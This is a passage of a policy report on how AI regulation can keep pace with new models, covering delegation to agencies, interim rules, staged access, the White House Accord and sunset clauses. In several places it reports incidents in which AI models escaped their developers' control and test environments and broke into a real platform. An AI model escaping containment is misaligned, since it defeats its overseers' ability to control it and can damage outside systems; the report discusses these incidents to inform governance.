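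As a result, an agency that wants to update an old law for new technology can no longer expect a court to accept its new reading of a vague phrase. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court had already required agencies to have clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. A federal agency that tried to license AI models under a decades-old consumer law would probably lose.

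The ruling still allows Congress to expressly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or to set "reasonable" limits, and this is the route that matters most for layering. A judge then checks that the agency stayed within the discretion it was given and reasoned properly. Courts also still defer to agencies on findings of fact. If Congress told an agency to define "fostering emotional dependence in minors" and to revise the definition as evidence came in, the resulting rule would be much more likely to survive a court challenge. The rule might still take years to write, since federal rules in the sample described earlier took about four years on average.

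### What officials can update in California, New York and Illinois

Without a federal law, three states have passed their own laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that this is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

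California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials cannot change that threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Another office can make rules on the narrow question of when a federal incident report may replace a state one. New York's RAISE Act gives officials more discretion, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the act.

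In these laws, the details that go out of date fastest, such as which test result calls for extra safeguards, are mostly in safety frameworks that companies write themselves. In California, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. So the details can keep up with new models, and outsiders can see what changed. But the regulated company does the job that an agency would do in the layered model, and it can loosen its own thresholds as long as it explains why.

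### Emergency powers and the Anthropic draft bill

When a model may be about to cause serious harm and no existing rule covers the case, someone needs the power to stop it at once. In the EU, that is the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff shortly before that date.

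The scientific panel adds some expertise. Its members held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control. They then helped write the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power for the US government. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a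 model evading its developer's controls.

The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. That goes further than *Loper Bright*, which still let courts give some deference to agencies' factual findings. The judge would also have to weigh the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

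Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are today. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible, but its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

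A good reason to involve a court is that an official could use a safety power to punish a company that had annoyed the government. Hashim traces the draft to that fear. But a court can review an order after it takes effect. Three days after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft by emergency order, without first proving its case to a judge. A similar power over AI could let officials suspend a model for a few days and require them to go to court to extend the suspension.

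A slow deliberative body could usefully settle the trigger in advance, because the threshold of "more than 50 people" and the choice of causes are both judgements about acceptable risk. A companion chatbot that drove 60 children to injure themselves would meet the draft's numerical threshold but not its requirement on causes. States could still act, because the draft exempts child safety laws from its limits on state power.

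### Handing the checks to private verifiers

Governments lack the staff to test every release, so several proposals give the work to private organisations. The most developed is "regulatory markets", from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private verifiers to check for them. The verifiers devise the tests and compete for business, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that let dangerous products through.

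The two federal bills differ on licensing evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would set standards for evaluators and license them, while Anthropic's draft would only require them to register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

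A fixed fee does not remove the conflict of interest, because the developer still chooses whom to hire next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat support his prediction. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

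The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement there over two years. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became far less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. The same method could be applied to software, although software is harder to measure than smoke. An agency could assign a tester to each companion chatbot at random and charge all the companies a common fee.

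US law also limits how much a private body can decide. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to calculate a levy on telephone companies because a federal agency kept the final say. Private verifiers can therefore test models and give advice fairly freely, but officials should keep the decision to withdraw a model.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

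The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has gone further than hiring outsiders. For decades it has let some employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf, largely because the makers have more engineers who know the aircraft. Boeing paid and managed the people who did this work on the 737 MAX. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

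The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed. The company later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but left it dependent on a single sensor at a time. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

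An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. In September 2020 the House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed mistaken engineering assumptions, concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

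Another inquiry, by a committee appointed by the transportation secretary, concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. Air travel had become extremely safe under that system, which is a serious argument for keeping it. That December, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do the delegated work. It also protected their right to speak to the agency directly and banned companies from interfering with them.

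The inquiries disagree more about delegation in general than about this case. Boeing changed the software after the FAA had formed its view of it, and the people who knew about the change worked for Boeing. AI developers can alter a model much faster than Boeing could alter an aircraft, and they have done so without changing the model's name. A verifier's approval should therefore apply to one dated version, and the developer should have to report any later change before users receive it.

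### Conditions for accountable delegation

These cases suggest six conditions for a legislature that hands decisions to a faster body. For companion chatbots they might look like this:

- The law states a purpose precise enough to guide a number. "Prevent chatbots from cutting children off from other people" tells an agency what to test for, and "ensure appropriate safety" does not.
- It sets limits. The agency may choose a failure rate within a stated range, say, but may not lower the minimum age.
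- The agency publishes reasons for each change, with the errors it expects and the people likely to suffer them.
- Legislators can veto a change. A three-month wait is bearable for a threshold but too long for a set of test conversations, so new tests could apply at once and lapse if legislators object.
- The power expires unless legislators vote to renew it. The EU's power over thresholds renews itself if nobody objects, which is a weaker check. (Expiry dates for the rules themselves are a separate matter.)
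- The people who check a chatbot do not depend on its developer for their pay, their next contract or their careers.

All six guard against a body that does too much or serves the wrong interest. The EU's power over the computing-power threshold comes close to meeting them, but the Commission has apparently left the threshold unchanged as models have changed. The Commission must act "when necessary", but it decides when that is. Reviews on fixed dates, such as the twice-yearly ones that Erben and colleagues recommend, would help if the Commission also had to publish its reasons for leaving the threshold unchanged.

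## What should apply while a decision is still pending?

Some rule always applies while people deliberate, even if nobody chose it. Existing law usually lets companies release a new AI model while an assembly or agency is still discussing it. A legislature could instead attach conditions to the release or make companies wait. Waiting protects best against irreversible harm, but its drawbacks grow the longer the deliberation takes. For the most capable American models, the companies and the White House set most of the interim rules in 2026, and the public had little say.

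### Release freely, release under conditions, or wait

An interim default is the rule that applies while a decision is pending. Suppose a citizens' assembly is considering whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may make payments from people's bank accounts without asking each time. In the meantime, the law could take one of three positions:

- **Release freely.** Companies may offer payment agents now, subject only to the laws that already apply.
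- **Release under conditions.** They may offer them with, say, a limit of €50 per payment and a duty to refund mistakes.
- **Wait.** Nobody may offer them until the assembly has reported and the legislature has acted.

The default while a decision is pending varies by product. A new medicine has to wait until a regulator approves it, while companies can usually sell new software at once. When the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI, it let companies sell those systems in the meantime without meeting the new requirements. Its Code of Practice, by contrast, gives developers of general-purpose models conditions to follow until standards exist.

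The default also affects who gains from delay. If companies may sell payment agents while the decision is pending, they have little reason to want a decision. If they must wait, they have a reason to supply evidence quickly, and their opponents have a reason to prolong the deliberation. In a 1989 article on contract law, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described "penalty defaults", rules that one side dislikes enough to reveal information to escape them. A legislature could apply this idea by making developers wait until they hand over their test results.

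### How the length of deliberation changes the choice

A simple model helps in choosing between permitting a practice and making companies wait. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the practice is harmful.
- b is the monthly benefit if it is harmless.
- h is the monthly harm if it is harmful.
- R is a one-off, irreversible loss if it is harmful.
- d is the number of months that the deliberation takes.

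Permitting the practice is the better default when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

(1 − p)bd > p(hd + R).

The table uses made-up figures: p = 0.1, b = 10 and h = 20.

| Irreversible loss (R) | Months (d) | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 108 | 24 | Permit |
| 1,000 | 12 | 108 | 124 | Wait |
| 1,000 | 24 | 216 | 148 | Permit |

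Without a possible irreversible loss, permitting is clearly better, with an average net gain of 7 a month (9 of benefit less 2 of harm). A one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 adds an expected irreversible loss of 100, which is the same over 12 months as over 24. The net gain from permitting takes about 14 months to outweigh that loss, so waiting is better over 12 months and permitting is better over 24.

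A restrictive default therefore does more harm the longer deliberation takes. With the same figures, waiting is right for a six-month assembly (a loss of 54 against 112) but wrong for a four-year rulemaking (432 against 196). This gives people who favour caution a strong reason to want quick deliberation.

That conclusion depends on when the irreversible loss occurs. In the model, release causes the whole loss at once, as might happen if a chatbot told everyone how to make a virus more contagious. But the loss could also build up month by month. If the loss of 1,000 is spread over the first 12 months and then continues at the same rate, the expected harm after 24 months is 248, compared with a benefit of 216. In that case, waiting remains better no matter how long deliberation takes.

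The answer also depends on p, the chance of harm, which people often disagree about. Over 12 months with R at 1,000, someone who puts p at 5% should permit the practice (114 for waiting against 62 for permitting), while someone who puts it at 15% should make companies wait (102 against 186).

The model leaves out who gains and who loses. A customer whose savings are stolen has no reason to accept the result just because thousands of others gained convenience. The model also leaves out what happens after the deliberation ends. By then millions of people may rely on payment agents, which would make a ban harder, as Collingridge warned. Waiting can also prejudge the decision, if developers abandon the product. And an assembly may learn things from a limited release that it could not learn from witnesses.

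The other important omission is permission with conditions. Suppose the conditions reduce the benefit by a fifth but prevent nine-tenths of the irreversible loss. Over 12 months, this gives a net gain of about 52, compared with a net loss of 16 for permitting freely and zero for waiting. But if the conditions prevent only a tenth of the irreversible loss, the result is a net loss of about 28, which is worse than permitting freely. A conditional default is therefore attractive only if there is good evidence that the conditions work.

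### Interim final rules in the United States

US agencies have long issued "interim final rules", which they put into effect without first proposing them, usually inviting comments afterwards.

ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, points out that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs rulemaking, never mentions interim final rules. Agencies mostly issue them under the Act's "good cause" exception, which lets agencies skip prior notice and comment when these would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

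Agencies often issue rules without prior notice. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), they gave none for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules from 2003 to 2010. A major rule is typically one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. Agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules they issued without notice. A later GAO report, also titled *Federal Rulemaking*, covers 116 major interim final rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic. Agencies cited good cause for about 71% of them.

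Agencies claimed good cause more often because of legal deadlines than because of emergencies. In the earlier study, GAO looked closely at 92 major rules for which agencies had made this claim. In 36 cases, the agency said that a deadline in the law left too little time for consultation. In 31, the law had already prescribed what the rule must say. Only 19 rules responded to an emergency. Some rules fell into more than one category. A legislature worried about falling behind on AI may also set tight deadlines, and an agency that cannot otherwise meet them may drop the public consultation.

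Issuing a rule first and consulting on it afterwards can work. In October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began, the Interior Department issued an interim rule on offshore drilling safety that drillers had to follow at once. The department took until August 2012 to respond to the comments with a revised final rule, but the stricter rule protected people in the meantime.

When agencies issue rules without prior notice, they often don't ask for comments afterward or don't follow up on the ones they receive. Of 123 major rules issued this way, agencies requested comments on 77, and on 26 of those they had neither replied nor issued a follow-up rule when GAO reported. One of the 26, which defined "pre-existing condition" under the 2010 health care law, had drawn 4,627 comments. Agencies had therefore both requested comments and followed up on only 51 of the 123 rules, or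 about 41%. That figure probably makes their record look worse than it was, because comments could have changed little where the law had prescribed a rule's content. The missing replies still mattered, because agencies often improved the rules when they did respond.

GAO recommended that the White House budget office tell agencies to respond to comments on such rules. The budget office doubted that guidance would achieve much, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

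The risk of a lawsuit gives an agency that skipped consultation another reason to consult after issuing the rule. Coghlan (2025), in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, explains that a court may strike down a rule if the agency had no good cause for skipping consultation, but is less likely to do so if the agency has since taken comments and issued a new final rule. This incentive is weak if nobody is likely to sue.

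Agencies can also use the exception to remove protections. In 2025 the budget office told them to use interim final rules to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations, and to interpret that category broadly, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). An interim procedure therefore lets an agency move quickly on whatever it wants to do first, whether or not that is cautious.

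### China's Interim Measures for generative AI

China used an interim rule to regulate chatbots within months of their becoming popular. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in April 2023 and took comments for about a month. In July, it and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The measures took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft, which is about half as long as the EU took to postpone its high-risk rules.

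The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information, label generated images and video, handle complaints and act against illegal content. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. For a large public chatbot, the default in practice was to wait for approval and then operate under conditions. Baidu, for example, opened Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, once it had approval.

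The consultation changed the text, mostly in the developers' favour. The draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version instead requires effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts research and development that does not involve offering a service to the public.

A short consultation can therefore catch requirements that nobody could meet. But the month-long consultation on the Measures did not open their political purpose to debate. Chinese users could hardly have campaigned for chatbots that criticise the Communist Party, so the consultation gave people who object to censorship little reason to accept the result.

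More than three years later, the Measures still appear to be in force. Chinese authorities have added to them, for example with detailed labelling rules that took effect in September 2025, but have not replaced them. The Measures have not prevented Chinese developers from releasing models frequently. Because they mostly regulate the service and its provider, they have not needed rewriting for each new model.

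### Why interim rules become permanent

Interim rules can last for decades. China's Interim Regulations on Value-Added Tax took effect in 1994, and a permanent law replaced them only in January 2026, 32 years later.

Temporary rules can become permanent even though officials rarely intend it. Once a rule is in force, the emergency seems to be over, and the staff who wrote it move on to more urgent work. Companies that have paid to comply may prefer the rule they know to a better one that would require new software. If payment agents operated for three years under a €50 limit, banks would build their fraud checks around that figure, and an assembly that preferred €20 or €200 would face objections unrelated to whether €50 was the right limit.

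An interim rule can last a long time and still be a good one. The €50 limit might turn out to work well, and reopening it every year would waste people's time. But officials justified skipping deliberation by the need to act quickly, and that reason no longer holds once there is time to deliberate. A rule that stays in place after that needs a better justification, such as a published reply to the people who objected to it.

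Permissive defaults can become permanent in the same way, although people notice it less because there is no document labeled "interim". A company that releases a product while no law covers it gains customers, who then have a reason to oppose restrictions.

### Notice before release

A release can also wait for a short, fixed period while officials examine the model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for this, under which developers could show the government their most capable models before release.

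Officials develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

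Even the voluntary version met resistance. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May. BGR called the signed version a "workable starting point" but acknowledged that some would disagree with the length of the 30-day window. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have also agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

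In thirty days, experts can run tests already chosen, but the public can't decide what tests should look for, since even the average citizens' jury takes five weeks from first meeting to last. Notice before release therefore works best when people have already settled the aims and limits.

In this case the public does not know what the limits are. The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

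The day before, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), had written to Trump asking him to publish it. Their letter had support from both the right and the left, including Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

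The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. That reason does not justify hiding how long a review lasts, who decides, or what happens if a model does badly.

### Staged access

Developers can also release a model to some people before others, or give different people different versions. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is available to everyone, with full safeguards. Claude Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted cybersecurity and life-science organisations, according to *'New and Improved' in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that draws on press reports.

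OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it said was its first model to cross the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, meaning it could find unknown software flaws and combine them into an attack without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave early access to companies that defend or run digital infrastructure, such as Cisco and Cloudflare, and planned to hold back the most powerful cyber capabilities from the general release. These companies could then repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

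In the model above, staged access is a release under conditions. It is meant to keep most of the benefit while making an irreversible loss less likely. It also leaves later choices open, because a company can widen access at any time. However, staged access cannot make people forget what they learned from a model or retrieve a model that others have already downloaded.

The safeguards can burden legitimate users. Parekh reports that OpenAI warned that its new monitoring system might flag harmless work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic said it had adjusted its cyber safeguards to raise 60% fewer false alarms.

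Companies also decide who counts as trustworthy, although the government has a role in some of the programmes. A large security firm is an obvious choice, but a rural hospital may need the protection just as much and have nobody to fill in the application. A public body could set the criteria for access without evaluating any models, and most of its criteria would still apply to the next release. The extra time that staged access provides also lasts only until a rival offers similar capabilities to everybody.

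### Company pauses and the antitrust suit

OpenAI went further in 2026 and paused its own training twice. By early September it had paused work on frontier models to strengthen the systems that contain them during tests, after models had escaped a test environment and broken into a real platform. By late September it had paused training again, according to Parekh's *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026).

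A pause in training does not necessarily delay releases. OpenAI launched more GPT-6 models in September and November, and the average interval between OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship releases stayed at 19 days, so the pauses did not give the public more time between releases that autumn. The effect on releases may appear later, since a company can keep selling and refining models it has already trained.

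Parekh thinks OpenAI acted partly to impress regulators and business customers before selling shares to the public, and partly because the model had become more dangerous. The company decided when each pause began and ended, so an assembly could not plan its work around a pause that might end the following week.

A company that stops alone also risks losing customers to rivals. A joint pause would reduce that risk but create a legal one, because US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

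The subscribers will need more than similar public statements to win. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that competitors' parallel conduct is not enough by itself to support a claim that they conspired. But even a weak suit could discourage cooperation, because company lawyers may advise executives not to discuss release dates with rivals.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, later asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

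The subscribers have a point even if their legal argument fails. A waiver would let a few companies decide together how long everyone else must wait for better models, and companies that benefit from less competition could abuse that power. A delay required by law would avoid this problem because companies would be obeying a public rule, and legislators would have to defend the length of the delay to voters.

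### The Pentagon's 30-day demand

In January 2026 the Pentagon directed the armed forces to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, according to *The 30-Day problem* by Enow, a public policy student at Oxford. Enow links the directive to a fear that democracies will fall behind authoritarian states, which can introduce AI without parliamentary debate or public consultation.

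That fear is the main argument for permissive defaults missing from the model above. If delay lets a military rival get ahead, each month of waiting does much more harm than inconveniencing users. But it is hard to tell how much more, and the argument could justify skipping almost any safeguard.

Enow argues that governments need not choose between speed and democracy. In her view, authoritarian governments' speed leads to failures that independent scrutiny might have caught, such as the false alarms from China's COVID-tracking apps that kept people confined. She would let elected representatives set broad limits and expert bodies make rapid technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review.

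The directive's effect depends on whether limits of this kind already exist. Legislators can decide whether software may select a person as a target without human approval even if they don't yet know which model the software will use, so thirty days need not shorten that debate. But it would shorten testing of the particular model. OpenAI and Anthropic release one or two more flagships in an average 30-day period, so testers who fall a month behind may find that commanders already want a newer model.

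The Pentagon's demand and the June executive order together also set a tight schedule. If a developer gave officials the full 30 days and then immediately released the model publicly, the military would have to deploy it within 60 days of the government first seeing it.

### The White House Accord

The broadest interim rules for American developers came from a meeting between the president and company executives. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI, with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

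1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including biological, chemical and cyber risks, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

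The Accord set no dates. On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| By | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A safety team of its own, an outside auditor under contract, and a published plan and schedule for building the technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Basic in-house standards for those controls and, as an aim only, a meeting of independent directors on whether the company is complying |

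These are release conditions of a kind, and they arrived quickly. The last deadline falls 124 days after the signing, while an average US rule takes about four years. But the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The deadlines are for hiring auditors, and Stan notes that there is none for finishing the audits. The wording on board committees is weaker still, since the companies "will aim to" hold a meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

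The Accord also has a narrow claim to legitimacy. The companies that must follow the commitments negotiated them with the administration, and the public had no formal chance to comment on the text. The EU's Code of Practice went through three rounds of comments. A nurse who worries about AI in hospitals, or a programmer who thinks the commitments go too far, would have little reason to accept the Accord unless they agreed with it.

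Its supporters can reply that the alternative was no agreement at all. The commitments followed a series of incidents in which models from several developers reached systems outside their test environments, and Congress was not close to acting. Parekh reports that a bill drafted in April to require safety testing was still on hold five months later, and that the chairman of the responsible House committee did not expect a vote on AI legislation before 2027. An imperfect interim rule may well be better than none, as long as it does not become a reason to stop working on a permanent one.

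Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Under the Accord, laws or regulations might eventually follow, but it sets no date for considering them.

The administration's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period in which it must consider how the government should handle rapid AI development, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The period ends in mid-February 2027. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would make about six more flagship releases by then.

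The task force could use that time to consult the public as well. The companies have promised minimum standards by the end of January, but the published deadlines do not require them to release the text. If the companies released it, the task force could invite comments and publish its replies, as agencies are supposed to do after an interim final rule. The standards could still apply from the first day, and people outside the six companies would have a chance to change them.

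## Do sunset clauses keep rules up to date?

Sunset clauses force lawmakers to return to a rule, but lawmakers often change only its expiry date. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. It could therefore help with interim rules that become permanent and AI rules that new models have overtaken. Three American laws on software and data provide evidence of how well this works. Reformers used the deadlines in one, a surveillance law, to win substantial changes. Congress has moved the expiry date of another, a cybersecurity law, three times since November 2025 and changed little else in it.

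### How a sunset clause reverses inertia

A permanent law stays in force until its opponents have enough votes to repeal it, while a temporary law expires unless its supporters have enough votes to renew it. The difference matters mainly because passing a law usually takes more than a bare majority.

Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. If senators are split 50-50 over a law, neither side has enough votes to repeal or renew it, so the law survives if it is permanent and lapses if it has a sunset clause. The clause changes the outcome whenever 41 to 59 senators support the law. A second chamber, a presidential veto and a crowded timetable all widen that range.

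A review clause only requires someone to re-examine the rule by a set date. If the review is late, or nobody acts on it, the rule stays in force. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relies on review clauses. The Commission must consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, and propose amendments "if necessary".

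EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules before the law's scheduled 2029 review. A legislature under enough pressure will reopen a law even if it has no review date, and setting a date creates little pressure by itself.

### The theory of temporary law

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen made the best-known case for expiry dates. He argued that lawmakers responding to a newly recognised risk should normally prefer a temporary statute, because they know little at that point and may be reacting to a recent shock. An expiry date lets them decide in stages, with more information at each stage.

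Sofia Ranchordás's *The Innovation State* (2015) proposes "sunrise clauses" and experimental regulations alongside sunset clauses. A sunrise clause delays the start of a rule so that developers have time to adapt. An experimental regulation applies for a limited time, often to a few firms or places, so that regulators can see what it does before extending it.

People who must comply with a temporary rule can't be sure it will last. Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep the law current as society changes, which gives people more certainty in the long run. This argument is more persuasive for a rule that companies can adapt to cheaply than for one that requires them to build a factory.

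Rebecca Kysar, also a law professor, rejects most of these benefits. Kysar (2011), *Lasting legislation*, argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. Every expiry date gives interest groups another reason to lobby, and lawmakers who enjoy the attention have a reason to keep renewals short. A busy legislature may also renew a law without reviewing it.

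There is little evidence to settle the argument. Bar-Siman-Tov, who ran one of the few large empirical studies, complains of a "dearth" of research on how legislatures use temporary laws in practice. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study of American states that he wrote with a colleague. The study found that sunset laws worked best when the threat of expiry was credible and renewal was an active choice. Otherwise the expiry dates became "symbolic deadlines". But the study measured economic gains, and a rule can be good for the economy without being up to date.

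### Exemptions for breaking digital locks

American copyright law generally forbids breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for uses that the ban would otherwise harm, such as repairing a tractor or looking for security flaws in a device. Each exemption lapses after three years.

To prepare each new set of exemptions, the Copyright Office invites petitions, takes several rounds of written comments and holds hearings. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, consults a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department and makes a recommendation to the Librarian, who issues the rule. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the latest round opened on 8 June 2023. The exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024, so officials spent nearly 17 months preparing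 a rule that lasts 36 months.

At first, supporters of an exemption had to prove their case again each time, even if nobody opposed them. In the 2018 round, the Office introduced a shorter process. A petitioner now declares that people still need the exemption and that the facts have not materially changed. Unless someone raises a meaningful objection, the Register can recommend renewal based on the earlier evidence.

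In the 2024 round, the U.S. Copyright Office received 37 renewal petitions, some for the same exemption, and 11 petitions for new or wider exemptions, according to its *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*. The Register of Copyrights recommended renewing every exemption that someone had petitioned to renew, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Only one exemption, which let people with physical disabilities use alternative controllers for video games, drew no renewal petition. It lapsed, although nobody had shown that disabled players no longer needed it.

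A perfect renewal rate could mean that officials rarely examine old exemptions closely, or that those exemptions are good. Either way, the shorter route lets officials spend their time on new requests, which come with new evidence. But users must still ask for each renewal, and they lose the exemption if they forget.

The three-year cycle can also delay new permissions. In 2024 the Office turned down an exemption for security research on AI. The next regular set of exemptions is not due until October 2027, when the researchers will be studying very different models.

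### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to warn the government and each other about cyber threats. It shields companies that do so from some lawsuits and exempts what they share from public records requests. Congress set the law to expire after ten years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 |
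| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law renewed it to 30 September 2026, backdated to the first expiry |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December 2026 |

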